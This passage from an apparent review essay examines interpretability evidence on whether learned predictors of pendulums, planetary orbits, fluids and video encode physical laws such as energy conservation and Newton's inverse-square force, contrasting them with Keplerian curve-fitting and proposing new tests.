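Research on language models gives the general idea some independent support. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) used a model's internal features to predict whether its answers would be correct. Many features predicted correctness on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar ones, the features that the model causally used were significantly better predictors than the rest.

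### Can a correlation of zero hide an effect?

The evidence that the predictors ignore energy depends on the values near zero. Liao and Cao take these to mean that the swap leaves the prediction essentially unchanged, but they don't measure how far the prediction moves. According to their appendix, they correlate the energy difference with the change in one output coordinate of the prediction.

If the coordinate is the pendulum's angular velocity, a large effect could cancel out. Suppose the swap makes the network treat a slow pendulum as a fast one. The predicted velocity might change from 1 to 2 for a pendulum moving right, and from −1 to −2 for one moving left. The same rise in energy produces a change of +1 in one case and −1 in the other, so over many pairs the correlation would be about zero even though every prediction had changed.

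In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recommend comparing the results of such experiments with the effect of replacing the whole hidden state with the donor's. In the language models they study, swapping only a learned direction often changes the output more than swapping the whole state. In one example the effect was three times as large, because swapping the rest of the state too would have partly reversed the change.

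The same reference, a swap of the whole hidden state, shows the problem with the pendulum test. After the swap, the network predicts the donor's next state, so its prediction changes completely. But if left and right swings are equally common, angular velocity doesn't correlate with energy, so the test would still give about zero and classify the entire hidden state as unused.

Liao and Cao propose that a quantity affects next-state prediction in their test if it is roughly a weighted sum of the outputs, as momentum is, and has no effect if it depends on them nonlinearly, as energy does. The symmetry argument also suggests another explanation, because a correlation with one output coordinate would tend to produce this pattern by itself. A better test would calculate the energy of the predicted next state and check whether it moves towards the donor's.

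Redundant information is another reason to distrust a result of zero. If a hidden state stores a pendulum's angle, angular velocity and energy separately, a later layer can recompute the energy from the first two, which the swap doesn't change. Liao and Cao trained networks to output an energy-related quantity, so the networks had to depend on energy. Their results show that a swap can miss much of this dependence. The correlation was +0.70 with 16 hidden units but only +0.19 with 64, although the probe's R² was 0.98 in both. For this reason, they treat their positive values as lower bounds. The values near zero need the same caution, even though swapping 5 or 16 directions together also had no effect they could detect.

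The swap also creates a contradictory hidden state, with the angle and velocity of one swing and the energy of another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push hidden states outside their natural distribution, sometimes harmlessly. Interventions can also produce false positives. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a direction that mixes two parts of a hidden state. One part varies with the quantity but doesn't affect the output, and the other could affect the output but normally stays constant. A swap along this direction activates the second part, so the output changes through a path the network doesn't normally use. Researchers disagree about how common this is, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

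The pendulum conclusion may well still be right, because the network receives the angle and angular velocity, which already determine the next state. But the conclusion comes from one preprint, and no one appears to have replicated it.

*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* reports the nearest related experiment. It trained a world model called DreamerV3 on pendulum video, then searched, without using energy labels, for a function of the hidden state that stays constant along each trajectory. In three trained models, this function correlated with the true energy at 0.967 to 0.975. When the models predicted 50 frames unaided, the function's value drifted. Nudging the hidden state at every step to bring the function back towards its starting value reduced the error in the predicted frames by 2.9% to 3.5%, while random constraints of the same form usually increased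 it. In one of the three models, however, 3 of 20 random constraints worked better than the energy-like one.

This is modest evidence that errors in energy contribute to errors in the forecast, but it doesn't contradict Liao and Cao, because the nudge changes whatever parts of the hidden state the function depends on. Those parts may include the stored angle and speed, so the nudge could correct those values without the model using energy as an intermediate.

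### Disturbing the blocks of a video generator

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) compared where information is readable with where it matters in small versions of the video generators Wan, CogVideoX and LTX-Video. To get hidden states for a real clip, they ran the denoising process backwards from the clip to noise. They trained a linear probe at every block to tell physically plausible clips from implausible ones.

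To measure a block's influence, they generated videos of plausible scenes while adding random noise to that block's output at every denoising step. The noise was half as large as the normal variation in the block's activations. They then ran each finished video through the backward process and used the probes to score how much less plausible it had become.

| Generator | Block with the most accurate probe | Blocks whose disturbance did the most damage |
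|---|---|---|
| Wan | 22 of 30 | Early, with a peak around blocks 3–5 |
| CogVideoX | 21 of 30 | The first few |
| LTX-Video | 17 of 28 | Early and late |

The blocks where a probe works best may not be the ones that most affect the video. Esmati and colleagues suggest that the generators establish physical structure early and that it becomes easiest to decode later.

Their experiment doesn't isolate physical structure, however. Random noise damages everything a block represents, including shapes and textures, and noise from an early block passes through all the later ones. Early disturbances might therefore do the most damage even to properties unrelated to physics. This can't be the whole explanation, because LTX-Video is sensitive in late blocks. The score also comes from their own probes, which might respond to any odd-looking video. Scoring the same videos for a property such as the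 object's colour would help separate these possibilities.

Even a perfect version of this experiment would show only which blocks affect plausibility. Esmati and colleagues say their interventions don't fully establish that the generators encode physical laws.

### The law without energy, and position without the law

A predictor can follow Newton's law exactly and still fail a test for the use of energy. For a short time step Δt, a pendulum obeys

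$$\omega_{i+1}\approx\omega_i-k\sin\theta_i\,\Delta t,\qquad \theta_{i+1}\approx\theta_i+\omega_{i+1}\,\Delta t$$

where θ is the angle, ω is the angular velocity and k depends on gravity and the pendulum's length. Energy doesn't appear in either equation. A network that ran this calculation would keep the energy nearly constant because the rule does so, just as a planet conserves energy without calculating it. If a probe found energy in its hidden states, replacing that value should do nothing. The right result for such a network is zero, so a zero isn't evidence that the law is missing.

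A model can use position without having the governing law. Doubling the distance encoded in a hidden state would weaken the pull in a predictor that applies inverse-square attraction and strengthen it in one that applies a linear restoring force. Both predictors use distance, but only the first has Newton's law of gravitation. The interventions on position in Wan 2.2 and on direction of motion in other video models therefore don't identify a law.

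Steering can push a model away from the law. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) studied Walrus, a model trained on simulations of fluids and other physical systems. They subtracted its average hidden state for smooth flows from its average for flows with vortices. Adding this difference to the hidden states during a forecast created vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed existing ones. Fear and colleagues judged whether a pattern appeared, while Liao and Cao's Poseidon-B experiment measured a correlation after one step, so its seemingly opposite result doesn't necessarily conflict with this one.

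The same addition produced spirals in a simulated chemical reaction, where fluid vortices don't exist. Fear and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Walrus has a general concept of rotation. But if the equations and starting conditions imply no spirals, a forecast with spirals violates the law. Strong steering also distorted the fluid's velocity and pressure, and the paper leaves open whether the steered results are physical.

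An intervention gives evidence about whether a model has the law when the law specifies how the output should respond. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, came closest to such a test with a recurrent network that predicts two colliding discs. They edited its hidden state once, to change one component of one disc's velocity, and let it predict twelve more steps without further input. They compared the result with a simulation that started from the changed velocity. Of the numbers of directions they tested, four was the smallest that met their criteria, which is another reason to doubt tests that replace only one direction. Edits to position failed the controls that check whether an edit changes only what it should.

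This edit tests more than whether the network uses the decoded velocity, because the discs also have to move and collide correctly afterwards. But the training data included trajectories with the same kind of velocity change, so the network may have learned those outcomes without learning a rule that applies beyond them. For an orbit predictor, the equivalent experiment would set the distance in the hidden state to many different values and plot the acceleration implied by the next predicted position. A curve that followed 1/r², including at distances absent from training, would be good evidence for the law. A correlation between distance and acceleration would not be enough, because the pull would also weaken with distance under a 1/r law.

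## Is a predictor without a force law missing any physics?

Suppose further tests showed that an accurate orbit predictor represents an ellipse but no force. It would still have everything it needs to predict the motion of an undisturbed planet around a single star. Researchers disagree about whether it would lack something that counts as physics. The disagreement is partly about what the network can do and partly about what "understanding" means.

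### The case for the ellipse

Kepler's ellipse is an exact solution of Newton's equation for one planet and one fixed star, so a force calculation can't improve on it. If GM and the direction of travel are known, four numbers describe the motion: the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation, and the planet's place on it. These numbers carry the same information as the planet's position and velocity.

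Liu and colleagues describe a model that fits curves to past data as "effectively memorizing the training distribution", which seems wrong when the curve is an ellipse. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, distinguishes memorising from finding a pattern by whether the model compresses the data. A lookup table grows with the number of examples, whereas an ellipse replaces 100 recorded positions with four numbers and also works for orbits that weren't in the training data.

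A defender of the ellipse can go further. Let F be the function that takes a planet's last two positions and returns the next one. An accurate two-position predictor computes F, whether it uses a force or an ellipse. Now subtract the straight-line continuation from its answer:

$$\mathbf{c}(\mathbf{r}_{i-1},\mathbf{r}_i)=F(\mathbf{r}_{i-1},\mathbf{r}_i)-(2\mathbf{r}_i-\mathbf{r}_{i-1})$$

For a short step, c is approximately the acceleration times Δt². Anyone who has F can therefore calculate the acceleration wherever F is accurate, and can even predict motion around two fixed stars, at s₁ and s₂, each with GM = 1:

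$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1}\approx 2\mathbf{r}_i-\mathbf{r}_{i-1}+\mathbf{c}(\mathbf{r}_{i-1}-\mathbf{s}_1,\mathbf{r}_i-\mathbf{s}_1)+\mathbf{c}(\mathbf{r}_{i-1}-\mathbf{s}_2,\mathbf{r}_i-\mathbf{s}_2)$$

Astronomers do something similar when they simulate the solar system by moving each planet along a Kepler ellipse for one step and then adjusting its velocity for the pull of the other planets.

The map from two positions to the next position contains much of the force law. But the person who writes the second equation supplies the rule that the pulls of two stars add up. The predictor never had to represent that rule. Freeborn's account requires the system itself to be able to derive the prediction. An investigator's later analysis, including a probe, is evidence about what the model contains but doesn't count as the system's own ability.

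### Mechanics without forces

Physicists can also state the law without starting from a force. *Lagrangian mechanics* starts from the difference between kinetic and potential energy, which for a planet of unit mass is |v|²/2 + GM/r. The planet takes a path along which the total of this quantity over time is stationary, meaning that small changes to the path leave it almost unchanged. *Hamiltonian mechanics* starts from the energy H = |p|²/2 − GM/r, where p is the momentum, and gets the motion from

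$$\frac{d\mathbf{r}}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial\mathbf{p}},\qquad \frac{d\mathbf{p}}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial\mathbf{r}}$$

The right side of the second equation is the force, which now appears as a slope of the energy.

A network could therefore use the potential, which varies as 1/r, and do poorly on a probe for the force. In Liu and colleagues' orbits, distances range from 0.1 to 3.6. If planets spent equal time at every distance in that range, a linear probe with access only to 1/r would explain 86% of the variance in 1/r². Their long-context network's score of 0.9 on force is close to that, so it can't rule out that the network uses a law in another form.

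This argument applies to other formulations of the law but not to the ellipse. All three formulations give the same acceleration for every state, and each can include a second star, which an ellipse can't.

### World models and degrees of understanding

Recent definitions of a learned "world model" mostly don't require a law. Vafa and colleagues define a world model as a set of states and a mapping from inputs to states. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term has no precise definition, and proposes that a network learns a world model if it recovers, in a non-trivial way, the hidden variables that generated the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require a simple function that reads a simplified description of the world from the hidden state. They leave the effects of actions to future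 work.

A Keplerian network can satisfy all three definitions. It may even satisfy the second better than a Newtonian network does, because the ellipse's parameters are the variables that generated Vafa and colleagues' data. Their simulator drew each orbit's size and eccentricity at random and then solved Kepler's equation.

Li and colleagues add conditions that exclude trivial cases. They call a world model *learned* if no equally simple function can read it from the raw input, *emergent* if none can read it from the output, and *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. With linear functions and randomly oriented orbits, a planet's position fails the first condition because the network receives it as input. The size of the force and the length of the ellipse's long axis both satisfy the first two conditions. Only the causal condition could distinguish them, and a network might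 satisfy it for both.

But these definitions don't support the view that accurate prediction is enough. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table, and they don't want to say it has a model of the game.

Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree. Kepler understood planetary orbits better than Tycho Brahe because he could use a geometric model to derive the positions that Brahe had recorded. Newton understood more, because he could derive the ellipses from an inverse-square force. Gauss understood still more, because he could explain the inverse square by the way an influence spreading evenly through three-dimensional space weakens in proportion to the area of a sphere, 4πr². On this ranking, a Keplerian network lacks some of Newton's understanding, just as Newton lacked some of Gauss's, but we still say that Newton understood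 orbits.

Freeborn also fitted two models to Brahe's observations of Mars. The first learned Mars's position in the sky directly from the date. It reproduced the observations and captured real regularities, such as the times when Mars appears to move backwards, but it contained no orbit. The second calculated where Earth and Mars were in space and learned only the parameters of their orbits. Its fitted values for Mars were an eccentricity of about 0.096 and an orbital period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687 days.

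The second model shows how much a few observations can determine once someone has chosen the right family of curves. It doesn't show that a network would discover ellipses, because Freeborn built in the ellipse, the sun-centred layout and Kepler's rule for speed along the orbit. Freeborn acknowledges this and leaves open whether a more powerful network could succeed without these assumptions.

### Is an accurate state enough for planning?

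A practical version of the argument for the ellipse is that an agent needs to know the world's state accurately in order to act, but doesn't need to know its laws. *Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support by arguing that the right model is the simplest one that preserves the distinctions relevant to the question. An ellipse meets that standard for forecasting the motion of a lone planet.

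A predictor without a force law is not enough in some cases. In one example, a ball rolls down a ramp into a tower of blocks, and the tower has the same shape whether it is made of wood or steel. The collision looks the same at first but ends differently. To predict the effect of its own push, an agent needs the masses and a rule for how they affect the motion, even if a passive observer could predict most videos without either.

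*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) tested planning with several learned models on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. One model's hidden states had collapsed. Linear probes recovered the state from each of the other four with an R² of 0.89 or 0.90, but planning success with those four ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%.

So a decodable state isn't enough for good planning. This is weaker evidence against the practical argument than it seems, because a state decoded at an R² of 0.9 isn't very accurate. The result also doesn't show that the worse planners lacked a law of motion, because they may have represented the state in a form that made good and bad plans hard to tell apart.

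### Why a law should carry over

Vafa and colleagues hold that Kepler's model could predict trajectories but could not explain the orbits or help with other problems. The MIT article draws a comparison with breeders, who knew how to select crops and animals long before Gregor Mendel found the laws of inheritance. Liu and colleagues likewise call prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model.

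The discovery of Neptune supports the view that a predictor without a force law is missing physics. In the 19th century, Uranus drifted from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the drift, and observers found Neptune close to that place in 1846. A model that only fit ellipses to orbits could only have recorded the misfit or adjusted the ellipse.

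### A planet that gets a push

A simpler disturbance would be easy to test on a network. The planet on the unit circle, with GM = 1, can serve again. When it reaches (1, 0), a push raises its speed from 1 to 1.2 without changing its direction. Its energy per unit of mass is now 1.2²/2 − 1 = −0.28, which determines half the long axis of the new ellipse, a. The planet is at its closest point to the star, so a(1 − e) = 1, and the rest follows:

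$$a=\frac{1}{2(0.28)}=1.79,\qquad e=1-\frac{1}{a}=0.44,\qquad r_{\max}=a(1+e)=2.57$$

Liu and colleagues trained their networks on orbits with values of a from 0.5 to 2 and eccentricities up to 0.8, each starting at the closest point. The new orbit is therefore ordinary for their networks, and only the change from one orbit to another is unfamiliar. The table compares continuing the old circle with applying Newton's one-step rule to the last two true positions.

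| Time after the push | True position | Error of the old circle | Error of the two-position rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.980, 0.238) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 0.4 | (0.922, 0.468) | 0.078 | 0.0003 |
| 0.6 | (0.831, 0.680) | 0.116 | 0.0003 |

Both methods miss the first position after the push, because nothing recorded before it was affected by the push. From then on, the two-position rule uses only points on the new orbit, since (1, 0) lies on both orbits. A predictor that fits one ellipse to 100 positions has a mix of points from both orbits for almost 20 time units, longer than the 15 the planet takes to complete its new orbit.

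This is a proposed test. Liu and colleagues compared their networks on undisturbed orbits, so their results don't show how either network would respond to a push.

The long-context network could fail for at least two reasons: it might be unable to predict the new orbit, or it might give too much weight to positions from before the push. Deleting those positions would distinguish the two. If the network then followed the new orbit, the old positions had caused the failure. The shortened history should resemble its training data, which included predictions from only two positions.

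The noise that Liu and colleagues added during training also complicates the test. At their best setting, 0.1 per coordinate, the network was trained with random errors larger than the planet's first two departures from the circle, so it could reasonably treat the push as noise for a few steps. A harder push or a network trained with less noise would make the test fairer.

Passing the push test would not prove that a network uses a force either, because a predictor that refits its ellipse to the last two positions at every step would also pass. The test shows whether the prediction depends only on the current state. Newton's law has this property, but so does any method that discards older positions quickly enough.

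### What experiments can decide

Adding a second star would test more directly whether representing the force helps. One could fine-tune the two-position and long-context networks on a small number of orbits around two stars and count how many examples each needs to predict new orbits. If an explicit force makes a law easier to transfer, the network with the more decodable force should need fewer examples. Training a network of each context length from scratch on the same examples would show how much of the advantage comes from the short context. If the two pretrained networks needed equally many examples, the force representation would have no demonstrated advantage on the kind of task meant to justify it.

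Experiments like these can show which disturbances a predictor can handle and how much new data it needs for the others, but not how widely it must work before it counts as understanding. Freeborn credits a person who can catch a ball with some understanding of how balls move, but expects the same person to miss on the Moon. Someone who requires success on the Moon could accept every measurement and still not call this understanding. Sendhil Mullainathan, the senior author on the study by Vafa and colleagues, told MIT that "even defining what understanding means was a challenge."
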